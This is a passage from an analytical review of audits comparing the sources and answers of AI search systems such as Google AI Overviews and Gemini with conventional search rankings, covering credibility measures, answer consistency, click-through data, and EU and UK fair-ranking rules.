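| Authority (HONcode) | An author or reviewer with credentials, or a government or academic publisher | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.19 |
| Complementarity (HONcode) | Wording that supports a doctor's care instead of replacing it | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

Even the largest gap, for authority, is only five percentage points. Software did the scoring, and on 29 test pages it agreed with human coders on 84% of all judgements but only 76% of those about authority. If such errors affect both lists equally, they would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Long questions don't seem to explain the gaps for authority and disclosure, which stayed the same when Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with single questions of 44 words or fewer. The gap for attribution disappeared.

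For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues counted sources with a "medium" or "low" credibility rating as questionable. These made up 10.6% of the search results, 11.4% of the Overview sources and 15.0% of Gemini's. Only about half of the sources had a rating, so the 0.8-point difference between Overviews and search is weak evidence of a real difference, but Gemini's figure is more notable. Very few sources in any of the systems had a "low" rating, from 0.2% for search to 0.6% for Gemini. Yang cites earlier research that likewise found low-credibility news sources to be relatively rare in conventional search.

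AI assistants can also look better or worse than web search depending on which search engine they are compared with. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, Bing had the highest credibility of all the systems, and AI Mode, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity fell between Bing and Google. Bing's lead came largely from bing.com itself, which has a good MBFC rating and made up 28% of the domains scored for Bing.

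An assistant could cite less credible sources than Google and still do much better than a search engine such as Mojeek. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) used scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites from 0 to 100. On an average first page, Bing returned 0.1 results from sites below the credibility threshold and Google 0.3, compared with 1.9 for Yandex and 2.9 for Mojeek.

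### Credibility by search rank

Xu and colleagues re-analysed their result because users pay more attention to links near the top of a page. For each query, they compared the average PC1 score of the Overview's sources with that of the first one, three, five or ten links, and with that of the full page.

| Search links included | Queries | AI Overviews | Search | AI minus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
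| First link | 5,020 | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First 3 | 6,534 | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First 5 | 6,942 | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First 10 | 7,342 | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Full page | 7,444 | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The sign changes because the search average falls from 0.777 to 0.618 as the list grows, while the Overview average hardly moves. The Overview average varies only because each row includes a slightly different set of queries. Google puts its most credible sites first, so a longer list includes less credible ones. If the first five links average 0.740 and the first ten average 0.696, links six to ten must average about 0.65, and later links must score even lower.

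A small example shows the same effect. Suppose five search results for the fasting question score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the Overview's sources average 0.75. With both lists unchanged, the Overview is 0.15 below the first result and 0.05 below the average of the first three, but 0.09 above the average of all five (0.66).

Much of the decline probably comes from social media. About half of the first-page links lead to platforms with user-generated content, and the platforms that have a PC1 score can lower the average sharply, as Facebook does with 0.407. A re-test by Xu and colleagues with other rating lists supports this. They compared each list with PC1 using only the sites that both covered. The Overviews' lead in PC1 was 0.133 on the sites that MBFC also rates, but 0.008 on those in a list by Lasser and colleagues, where the Overviews and the first-page results both averaged more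 than 0.8. The second set must therefore contain few low-scoring sites, and the lead almost disappears without them.

The researchers also compared the full list of links, giving each link less weight the lower it appeared. When the weight halved at each step, the first three links carried almost 90% of it, and search was ahead by 0.016. When the weight fell by only 20% at each step, the first three carried about half, and the Overviews were ahead by 0.021. Whether Overviews give a person better sources than search therefore depends on how far down the page that person reads.

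All these differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of queries even a tiny difference can be. Only the full-page gap is large relative to the variation between queries. The comparison is also one-sided, because the researchers shortened the search list but always used all of the Overview's sources. A reader who looks at only the first three search results may well look at only the three sources an Overview shows by default, and those could be better or worse than the rest.

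### Which disagreements the length of the list could explain

The clearest apparent contradiction is between Xu and colleagues, who found better sources in Overviews than in search results, and Agnoli and colleagues, who found worse ones. Agnoli and colleagues' health audit used only the top five search results. When Xu and colleagues' trending queries are also limited to five links, search comes out ahead there too, though by a margin close to zero. The health audit also excluded videos, Reddit and Quora, which removed many of the links that lower the average quality of a full results page. When the lists are of similar length, Overviews are level with the top search results or slightly behind in both audits.

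Agnoli and colleagues offer another explanation, that scoring whole domains is coarser than checking individual pages. This may matter, but their largest gap is for authority, which is the criterion most like a domain score because any page from a government or academic publisher passes. The gaps are smaller for references, dates and disclosures, which have to be checked on the page itself.

The length of the results list may also explain the finding on politicians. Grossman and colleagues used fewer than nine organic results on average and found almost no difference between Overviews and search. Overviews were ahead by 0.100 on the trending political queries, where the comparison used the full page of results. But the questions in the two audits were also very different, and Gemini's higher share of questionable sources needs a separate explanation.

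The disagreement with Aral and colleagues is harder to resolve. Xu and colleagues suggest that broad labels may have concealed differences between sources, but when they re-tested with MBFC's ratings, the Overviews still led by 0.106 on the full page. The labels alone can't explain the reversal. A shorter search list would shrink the lead, but the Overviews were still slightly ahead at ten links in the spring 2026 data. The other possible explanations are differences in the queries, the countries, the share of sites without a rating and the date. The earlier data end in November 2025, and Google may have changed how it chooses sources since then.

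PC1 draws on the same kinds of ratings as MBFC and the Lasser list, so agreement among the three is weak confirmation. Burdisso and colleagues offer an independent measure, which estimates a news site's reliability from its links to and from other news sites. On that measure, the Overviews scored 0.007 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Researchers could separate some of these causes using the data that Xu and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues have each published. Scoring the sources in the health audit with PC1 would change only the measure and keep the questions, date and list length the same. If the Overviews scored clearly higher than the top five, the page-level criteria would be the likely reason for the disagreement. If they scored the same or lower, the length of the search list would be the better explanation. Researchers still would not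 know whether Google changed its selection between April and September 2026.

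## Checking whether different sources lead to different answers

Two assistants can cite completely different pages on intermittent fasting and still give the same advice, for instance that it suits most healthy adults but not people with a history of eating disorders. The choice of sources matters more to a reader if one assistant leaves out that warning, or if the two disagree about whether to fast.

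### Coverage of concepts

Kirsten and colleagues compared the content of AI answers and search results by looking for concepts, meaning distinct points or themes. For each query, they pooled the AI answers with Google's organic results and had a language model propose a list of concepts. A second model identified which texts contained each concept. A system's coverage is the share of the list that appears in its output, with the ten organic results counted as one output.

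Average coverage ranged from 0.71 for GPT-4o with an optional search tool to 0.78 for Gemini, the same as organic search. Answers with equal coverage can still include different concepts. If the list for the fasting question has ten concepts, an AI answer and the search results can each mention eight but have only six in common. On average, the AI systems shared 60% to 68% of concepts with organic search.

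Another result from the same audit suggests that much of this difference in content comes from ordinary variation in the answers or in the labelling, not from the sources. The researchers changed a setting that controls how much web material OpenAI's models take in. The change had almost no effect on the number of sources or on coverage, yet on one set of chatbot questions, the answers under any two settings shared only about 65% of their concepts. An AI system may therefore differ from search about as much as it differs from a slightly adjusted version of itself. This comparison is rough and covers only one company's models.

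GPT-4o with optional search cited hardly any pages but still covered 71% of the concepts, so for most of these questions a model can cover nearly the same range of points from memory. On trending queries, its coverage fell to 51%, compared with 67% for organic search and 72% for GPT-4o Search, which searches by design.

Organic search also had higher coverage on the tenth of queries where the systems agreed least, with a median of 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for GPT-4o with optional search. Many of these queries were vague or incomplete, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". A short answer usually covers only one meaning of a query, although a results page has room for several. When asked "who is john malone at cc", the two GPT-4o systems described a professor, and the other engines described a billionaire businessman.

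These figures count only the titles, addresses and snippets of the search results. In a pilot with 60 queries, Kirsten and colleagues used the full text of the pages instead. The pages together covered 95% of the concepts, and the AI systems covered 50% to 67%. Not all of the extra material was useful, since the pages for a question about when Tetris was created added concepts such as "Cold War Context" and "Future Gaming Trends". The average page also had about 27,000 characters, while Gemini's answers, the longest of any system, averaged about 2,300. A person will learn more from opening and reading seven pages than from an AI answer, but probably not from only skimming the snippets.

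### Verdicts on yes-or-no questions

Kirsten and colleagues selected 209 yes-or-no questions on which a separate language model's output was split almost evenly between yes and no. They had another model label each response as affirmative, negative or mixed. Of the AI answers, 55% were affirmative, 19% negative and 26% mixed. All ten organic results had the same label for only 16% of the questions. The researchers conclude that conventional search spreads disagreement across several results, while an AI system resolves it into a single answer.

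The search results disagree less than the 16% figure implies. The "mixed" label also covers text that takes no position, and a snippet may end before the page reaches its conclusion. Nine results that say yes and one that takes no position would count as a lack of agreement. Ten labels are also unlikely to all match, even when most of them do. If each result independently had an 83% chance of carrying the most common label, all ten would agree only about 16% of the time. The results may therefore mostly agree, but a search user can still see the one that doesn't.

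An AI system's verdict can also change when someone asks the same question again. The table shows how often the label changed between two runs, with the temperature set to zero where the system allowed it.

| System | Changed after 5 minutes | Changed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search tool | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% |
| Google AI Overview | 17% | 16% |
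| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% |

Some of these changes were from "yes" to "it depends", but others were complete reversals. An AI Overview first said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later said that it does. Verdicts changed only slightly more often after a day than after five minutes, which suggests that the cause is randomness in the systems rather than new information on the web. If an Overview and an assistant disagree about fasting, an auditor would need to repeat the question several times before attributing the disagreement to their sources.

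Grossman and colleagues found that, on debate questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The questions included whether to use robots in the military and whether to restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. Some answers that opened with a yes or a no may have presented both sides further down.

The Overviews' tendency to take a side seems more likely to come from how Google has set up each product to begin an answer than from unusual sources. The Overviews' sources came closest to search results on these questions, and Gemini, whose sources were less similar, rarely opened with a verdict. Grossman and colleagues did not label the positions of the search results, so it isn't clear whether the Overviews' verdicts matched the majority view among those results.

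### Similar answers from different websites

The audit of Baidu and Google by Li and colleagues seems at first to show that different sources can produce much the same answer. The researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. For the 331 questions that produced an overview in all three settings, they then calculated cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts have more similar numbers.

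| Settings compared | Median similarity of answers | Jaccard similarity of websites |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Chinese and Baidu in Chinese | 0.813 | 0.032 |
| Google in Chinese and Google in English | 0.791 | 0.034 |
| Google in English and Baidu in Chinese | 0.701 | 0.008 |

Li and colleagues warn against reading this as a link between the two measures. The answer scores compare replies to the same question, but the website scores pool all the questions, so two overviews on one question may have shared more sources than these figures suggest.

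The answer scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers give no scores for contradictory or unrelated answers to compare them with. Two answers to one question will normally be about the same subject, so they may score well even if one calls fasting safe and the other calls it dangerous. The researchers' software also read only the first 128 tokens of each overview, which would often leave out later warnings and exceptions.

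Grossman and colleagues provide better evidence that sources and text are connected. They compared each of 200 lightly edited queries with its original, measuring how similar the two source lists were and how many words the two answers shared. The correlation between these measures was 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these values gives the share of variation in text similarity that differences in source similarity account for, about 38% for Overviews and 30% for Gemini.

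The correlation doesn't establish that the sources changed the text. A question with one simple answer may produce stable sources and stable wording, while a vague question may produce neither. Comparing words is also a poor way to compare meaning, since "avoid fasting if you are pregnant" and "expectant mothers should not fast" have almost no words in common. Kirsten and colleagues found that average concept coverage hardly changed over two months, even though most of the links in the Overviews did. New sources may often change an answer's wording more than the range of points it makes.

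### How much the sources shape the text

A more direct test is to alter the sources and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues had a search-enabled version of GPT-4o collect snippets from the web, then gave the snippets to GPT-4o and asked for a ranked list. In one test, they shuffled the snippets before asking again. In another, they swapped two names wherever they appeared, so that praise for one became praise for the other. They also repeated the shuffling test with an instruction to use only the snippets and ignore prior knowledge.

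The table shows how many places the average name moved. Popular subjects included family SUVs, and niche ones included family law firms in Toronto.

| Change to the snippets | Popular subjects | Niche subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Shuffled order, snippets only | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Two names swapped | 2.60 | 4.63 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model ranks well-known products mainly from memory, using the snippets as confirmation, but depends on the snippets for niche subjects. They describe the changes for popular subjects as mild. However, shuffling a list of ten names at random would move each by 3.3 places on average, so a shift of 2.30 is not small. The figures for niche subjects are higher than 3.3, so either those lists were longer than ten or names dropping out of a list added to the total.

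The test with swapped names is also weaker than it appears. If the model followed the snippets exactly, the two names would trade places and the others would stay where they were, which would move the average name only about 0.7 places in a list of ten. The shifts in the table are much larger, so they must come mostly from general instability, especially as shuffling alone produced nearly as much movement. A better measure would be how often the two swapped names traded places, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

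Other results from the same experiments support the researchers' conclusion better. They asked GPT-4o to compare the names two at a time and built a second ranking from the winners. For popular subjects, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. For niche subjects, the correlation was 0.56, which suggests that the model had no stable ranking of its own. On average, 16% of the names in rankings of popular subjects did not appear in any snippet. For the car brand Infiniti, the figure was 73%, compared with 6% for Toyota. Some of these names may have appeared elsewhere on the pages, since the model was given only extracts, but many probably came from its training.

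In their health audit, Agnoli and colleagues compared how well citations supported an Overview with how good its medical advice was. Software found support on the linked pages for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check, or an estimated 56.7% after correcting for its strictness. Another model graded the answers against criteria written by physicians, and the average Overview earned 39.3% of the points for accuracy and completeness.

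The two measures had a correlation of 0.01, so Overviews with well-supported statements gave no better advice than the rest. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% against 39.2%). The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06, on short, single questions.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The web pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages it retrieves. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and suggest comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

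The scoring may also have hidden a relationship. Of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost, 89% were for missing content rather than incorrect statements. A citation check covers only what the answer says, so an Overview can have a supporting page for every sentence and still omit the symptom that should send a patient to hospital. The comparison with uncited Overviews avoids this problem but has another, because those Overviews answered longer and more complex questions. The near-zero correlation is good evidence that citations are a poor guide to medical quality, but much weaker evidence that the sources have no effect on the text.

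Even when an answer uses its sources, it may not use them equally. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and compared the answers with the pages they cited. Wikipedia and longer pages influenced the text more than their proportionate share. Social media and discussion forums influenced it less, by up to 22 percentage points, and so did pages with a negative tone. If the same pattern holds for fasting, an answer might cite a forum thread about someone's bad experience but take nearly all its content from Wikipedia. Counting that thread as one of four sources would overstate how much the reader learns from ordinary people.

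Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. With search, tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from 2.5% of the text to 1.5%. Words expressing certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7%, although the researchers say that search reduces hedging while preserving confident language. The average answer grew from 87 words to 140, so both versions contained roughly two tentative words each. The share of tentative words therefore seems to have fallen mostly because the answers got longer. AI Overviews had a smaller share, at 1.0%, but they come from a different model, so retrieval may not be the reason.

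For very recent events, a single source can determine the whole answer. On the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, but before the fight began, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" and received an Overview that named Paul as the winner. The Overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won.

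### What readers click on

How much the source list matters to readers also depends on whether they open the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, used browsing data that 900 American adults had agreed to share. In March of that year, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Huang and colleagues report from the Pew data that people clicked on a link cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. People clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared.

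Google rejected these findings, calling the methodology flawed and the 68,879 searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The summaries also may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions, and many questions have short answers that a user could have found in a snippet without clicking.

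An experiment can address this problem by randomly assigning who sees a summary. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on organic results by 38% and increased searches with no clicks by 33%. Users did not report being more satisfied. The drop in clicks is somewhat smaller than the difference in the Pew data. The type of question may explain part of the Pew difference, but the two studies also covered different people and periods.

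These findings don't measure how often people check the sources in ChatGPT or Perplexity, whose users may behave differently. But for Google, the 1% figure implies that a change in the cited sources, such as a better medical page, will reach most readers only if it changes the text of the summary.

### Experiments on attitudes

The text of AI summaries can influence what people think. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Yiwei Xu, Saloni Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with mock search pages. According to the spring 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues, a different team, people exposed to AI summaries in the experiment shifted in both their attitudes and their support for policies.

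Such an experiment isolates the effect of the whole summary, including its wording, its position on the page and any stance it takes. It can't show that the choice of sources caused that effect, because a model could have written an equally persuasive summary from Google's top ten results or from memory.

To isolate the effect of the sources, researchers could have one model write summaries of similar length for the same question, some from the pages an AI system cited and some from the organic search results. They would need several summaries from each set, because a model can reach different verdicts from the same question and pages. They would then show each participant one summary at random. If participants' attitudes differed no more between the two sets of sources than between summaries written from the same set, the choice of sources would have had no detectable effect on what they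 thought about that question.

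## Deciding whether search rankings are a fair baseline

Most audits of AI sources compare them with a search ranking, usually Google's. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose an AI Overview on intermittent fasting cites a fitness magazine that Google ranks fortieth and leaves out a hospital that Google ranks second. An auditor studying exposure would ask which websites readers now see and which they no longer see. An auditor studying quality would ask whether the magazine is a worse source than the hospital. An auditor studying slant would ask whether the system favours certain kinds of source, such as sites that promote fasting or sites that Google owns.

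The ranking is a good baseline for exposure, a limited one for quality and a poor one for slant.

### Exposure

An auditor studying exposure can use a search ranking as the baseline, even a poor one, if it shows what people would have seen without the AI answer. If Google used to send readers to a poor page and the AI Overview omits it, that page has still lost exposure. Grossman and colleagues used the first page of results because earlier research found that more than 97% of clicks go to links there.

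Publishers can lose money when they lose exposure. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan in which AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. They also cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, in which the median publisher's traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 was 10% lower than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported declines as gains. The Wikipedia study was designed to isolate the effect of Overviews, but the survey can't separate it from other changes during that year. Even a site that an Overview cites may lose money, since at least 50.6% of the cited pages in the spring 2026 audit carried display advertising, which earns little if nobody clicks through to the page.

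The organic results below an Overview may differ from what people would have seen without it, because Google could leave out pages that the Overview already cites. An auditor could check by sending each query again with "-AI" added, which Grossman and colleagues say removes the Overview, and comparing the two lists of organic results. Even small edits to a query can change the ranking, so it would be sensible to repeat the check with Google's "Web" filter.

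Long questions create a bigger problem. Agnoli and colleagues point out that people can now put a complicated question to Google in one search instead of several. Before AI answers, someone worried about fasting while taking diabetes medication would probably have typed "fasting diabetes", read a page or two, and then searched for the name of the drug. For the long questions in the health audit, the 44.4% overlap is therefore with a list of top five results that hardly anyone would have seen. The results of the shorter searches would be a more realistic baseline for what people would have seen.

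With chat assistants, the auditor also has to guess where the person would have gone instead, and Google is usually the best guess. According to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK. That count included AI queries that draw on web search. But people also ask ChatGPT some questions they would never have searched for, and for those there is no earlier exposure to compare.

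### Quality

Agnoli and colleagues make the case for using search rankings to judge quality. Google has developed its ranking over about 30 years, and its criteria are particularly strict for health, where it places government and academic sites above commercial ones. Google also publishes detailed guidelines for the people it pays to rate search results. It uses their ratings to judge whether a change to its systems is an improvement, not to decide where an individual page appears. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the ranking is meant to achieve, and decades of research on search engines have shown where it tends to fail.

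Based on their results, Agnoli and colleagues recommend holding AI Overviews to at least the standards Google uses to rank health information. This is a modest demand, because Google decided long ago that health questions require especially reliable pages, and readers need those pages just as much when the answer comes as a paragraph.

However, a specialist clinic's page could meet every health criterion and still rank thirtieth because its wording doesn't fit the query. Top-ranked pages don't always meet the standard either. In the same audit, only 35% of the top five results passed the disclosure test. The words "at least" in the recommendation are therefore important, because an Overview with sources only as good as the top five would still rely mostly on pages without a disclosure.

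The comparison also covers only the sources, not the advice. For some questions, the physicians who wrote the grading criteria had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, and 22.2% of the Overviews on those questions contained one. That figure is alarming, but Agnoli and colleagues did not grade the top five search results in the same way, so we can't tell whether a person reading those results would have come across more or fewer such claims.

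A search ranking is clearly the right baseline for one purpose, testing Google's statement that "top web results" back up its Overviews. This test doesn't depend on whether the results are good, since the statement is about those results. Xu and colleagues reasonably treat the 29.8% of cited domains missing from the first page as a transparency problem, whether or not the sources are credible. But they also infer that Overviews select sources by a mechanism distinct from Google's ranking algorithm. The evidence doesn't establish this, since sub-queries could produce the same mismatch.

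### Search rankings are selections too

People criticised search engines for hiding parts of the web long before AI answers existed. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically favoured sites that had many incoming links, or the money and skill to suit the engines' criteria, partly by design and partly by accident. They doubted that competition would correct this, because users wouldn't notice the absence of pages they had never heard of. They wanted search engines to disclose their ranking rules. Critics now make almost the same complaint about AI answers, which they fault for falling short of conventional search rankings.

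Commercial pressure on rankings has also grown since then. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the high-ranking reviews contained affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Higher-ranked pages also tended to be more heavily optimised for search engines and showed signs of poorer writing. These results are now several years old, and Google has changed its ranking many times, but they are still a good reason not to assume that an assistant is wrong to ignore Google's top ten for "best budget headphones".

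Some comparisons are still useful despite these defects. If AI sources do worse than a flawed ranking, that is a serious criticism of the AI, but if they do better, the ranking may simply be bad. The finding by Agnoli and colleagues that Overviews did slightly worse than the top five results is therefore less open to this objection than the finding by Xu and colleagues that Overviews did better than the full results page. The lead that Xu and colleagues found disappears when the search list is cut to the top few links.

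This reasoning works only if quality is measured independently of the ranking, which was only partly true in the health audit. The largest gap was in authority. Government and academic publishers pass the authority test automatically, and Google's health ranking also favours them, so some of the gap may show only that Overviews depart from Google's preference for institutions. Most doctors would probably share that preference, but an auditor who doubted it would need a different test, such as whether the medical statements on each page are correct.

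A search baseline deserves more trust on subjects where there is less money to be made from ranking first. Sellers have a strong incentive to push their pages up the rankings for headphones, mattresses or credit cards, but hardly anyone has that incentive for a question about phosphorylated proteins.

### Links to choose from and evidence for an answer

A results page helps people choose what to read, so it benefits from variety. Someone who types "intermittent fasting" may want an explanation, a meal plan, an app or a discussion with other people who fast, and ten links can cover all of these. An assistant answering "is intermittent fasting safe?" needs evidence for each part of its answer, perhaps a clinical trial, a guideline on diabetes and a page about eating disorders. It doesn't need the app, and if four of the top five links explain the same basic facts, it needs only one of those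 four. On this view, a competent assistant's sources would overlap little with search results.

The argument explains why an assistant's sources differ from the search results, but the assistant's sources should still be as reliable. A qualified author and honest disclosure of who paid for the page matter in both cases. Auditors can compare the two sets of pages on those qualities and give less weight to whether the pages are the same.

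The difference in purpose also makes a bad source more harmful in an AI answer. A search user can skip a link they distrust, but someone reading an Overview has to open the citations and work out which sentences came from a source before they can disregard it. One Overview named the winner of a boxing match that hadn't started, based on a satirical Facebook post that would have done little damage as one link among ten. Average source quality that is acceptable in a list of links may therefore be too low for an answer, so an audit that finds the two equal doesn't show that the answer is good enough.

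### Google and Bing

Conventional search engines rank sources differently from one another. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries and found an average rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.14. The score between Google Search and Google's AI Overviews was higher, at 0.23. Taken at face value, these scores mean that switching from Google to Bing changes a person's sources more than staying on Google and reading the pages cited in the Overview instead of the ranked links.

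The two scores come from different numbers of queries, and 100 queries is a small sample. Google's search and its Overviews also share an index, so their results should be more alike than those of products from rival companies. Even so, a low score between Google and an AI system doesn't prove that the AI system is defective, any more than the low agreement between Google and Bing proves that Bing is.

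The choice of search engine matters even more in audits of ChatGPT, which may use Bing or another provider. If an assistant passed on Bing's results for the user's own query unchanged, it would score about 0.14 when measured against Google. The auditor might then report that AI had radically altered the selection of sources, even though the assistant had selected nothing itself. To avoid this mistake, an auditor needs results from the search engine the assistant actually uses, and the developer may not disclose which one that is.

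Google's ranking, the usual baseline, is stable enough to serve as a reference. Its results vary far too little between repeated runs to explain the disagreement with Bing. Google is also the right baseline for measuring exposure in any country where nearly everyone uses it. It is a less obvious baseline for measuring quality, since several AI systems in the audit by Zhang and colleagues fell between Google and Bing.

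Google's and Bing's rankings may become more alike. In July 2026, the European Commission specified which query, click, view and ranking data Google must share with rival search engines, including AI services that search the web. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul this decision and grant interim relief. If rivals get the data and use it to adjust their rankings, agreement between search engines will be weaker evidence that they independently found the best pages.

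### One company on both sides of the comparison

In audits of AI Overviews, Google controls both the sources the Overviews cite and the search results they are compared with. Suppose an Overview shares three of its nine sources with the organic results in January and six in June. Google may have made its Overviews rely more on the ranking, or it may have moved the pages they cite up the ranking, and the overlap score would be the same either way. Quality comparisons have the same weakness. In the spring 2026 audit, the top five links were so narrowly ahead that a tiny decline in the search results would put the Overviews in front, even if their sources hadn't improved.

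This would matter more if regulators began to judge Overviews by how closely they match search results, because Google could then meet the standard by changing whichever product was easier to change. There is no evidence that it has done so, but it changes both products constantly. In May 2026 it announced updates to its AI features and plans to build AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user, into Search.

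Auditors can deal with much of this problem by saving both lists each time and scoring them separately against a measure that Google doesn't control. If the gap closes, they can see which list's score changed. Linking that change to a particular decision at Google would still be difficult, although new British rules on announcing ranking changes may help. Comparisons between Google Search and another company's assistant are less affected, since Google can change only one of the lists.

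### Slant and search neutrality

To say that a selection is slanted, an auditor needs some idea of what an unslanted one would look like. A search ranking can't supply this, however familiar it is. For a given question, let each quantity be the share of sources that favour fasting:

AI share − search share = (AI share − balanced share) − (search share − balanced share)

The left side is what the audit measures. The first bracket on the right is the AI's slant, which the auditor wants to know, and the second is the search engine's slant. The audit measures the AI's slant correctly only when the second bracket is zero. The table shows three invented cases in which balanced evidence would be split evenly.

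| Search results favouring fasting | AI sources favouring fasting | Gap the audit measures | AI's actual slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | +20 points | +20 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | +20 points |
| 70% | 50% | −20 points | 0 |

In the second row, the auditor misses the slant because search has the same one. In the third, a balanced system looks biased against fasting. The auditor can't tell the three situations apart without knowing the balanced share. For a medical question, a careful review of the trials might provide an estimate of that share. But people disagree about what balance would mean for a question like whether a country should admit more immigrants.

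Lawyers debated the fairness of search rankings years ago under the name of search neutrality, the idea that a search engine should treat all websites even-handedly. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the law professor James Grimmelmann examined several versions of the idea and found most of them incoherent or unhelpful. A search engine exists to put some pages above others, so it can't treat them all alike. Relevance depends on what the user wants, and two people can want different things from the same words. Website owners who complain of an unfair demotion often assume that their site deserved its earlier position. Grimmelmann thought it better to ask whether a search engine helps its users find what they are looking for.

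Auditors of AI can make the same assumption. If they call it bias when an Overview omits the page that Google ranks first, they imply that the page deserved first place. Grimmelmann's argument still leaves room to criticize rankings. An auditor can ask whether a system gives weight to something that nearly everyone agrees should be irrelevant, such as whether the site's owner buys advertising from Google. Testing this requires comparing similar sites that differ only in that respect, but it doesn't require a theory of the ideal ranking. Lawmakers have taken a similar approach.

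### Fair ranking in European law

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. It also requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory.

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in Google Search. According to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than competitors' results, for instance by placing them at the top of the page or adding pictures and filters. The larger figure in the title includes a separate fine over Google's app store.

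According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission applied a test with three conditions: Google offers a service distinct from search and displays it among or beside the results, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own more favourably. Ranking here covers every form of relative prominence, including how often a service appears, how much information it shows and what users can do with it on the page. The Commission did not have to prove harm.

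The Commission's decision weakens some search baselines more than others. It mainly concerns the special units that Google adds to the page, such as product boxes and interactive maps. For example, Google's own sports panel gets a prominent place, while rival sports sites appear in the ordinary ranking. An audit that uses only organic results leaves out most of what the Commission objected to, but one that counts every link on the page would include unlawfully favoured material for European shopping or travel queries. The decision has little bearing on either kind of audit when the questions are medical.

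The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to them, and the Commission says talks continue. The decision's reasoning may not transfer easily to a case about AI, although PPC Land considers it a ready template for one. One of the Commission's arguments about the sports panel was that Google built it mostly from data licensed from selected partners instead of searching the whole web. That argument fits AI Overviews less well because they use Google's web index. Google also argued that a search result can take any form, including a direct answer, and the Commission accepted that point. A Frankfurt court, hearing a surgeon's complaint about an Overview, interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly but acknowledged that the status of such summaries is unresolved. If an Overview counts as part of search rather than a separate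 service, it may be difficult to argue that Google breaks the rule against favouring its own services just by placing the Overview above the links.

### The British requirement

The CMA has dealt with AI answers more directly. Its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* imposed obligations on Google on 17 June 2026 that take effect on 17 December. Google must use objective and non-discriminatory criteria for organic results, for the results shown inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, and for the position of organic results relative to those features. It may not take into account whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another commercial arrangement with it, has exercised legal rights against it, or has opted out of having its content used in AI. Google must also judge its own products by the same criteria as equivalent products from others.

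The CMA did not define "objective". Some of those it consulted wanted criteria based on standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA replied that the word's plain meaning was clear enough (*Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, 2026). Its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give relevance, quality and user context as examples of acceptable criteria. These are sensible aims, but two engineers could apply all three honestly and still produce different rankings, so an auditor cannot use them to calculate whether a list of results is fair.

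| | EU: Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | UK: Fair Ranking requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | A gatekeeper may not favour its own services over similar ones | Google must rank by objective, non-discriminatory criteria |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Outside the July 2026 decision; talks continue | Included |
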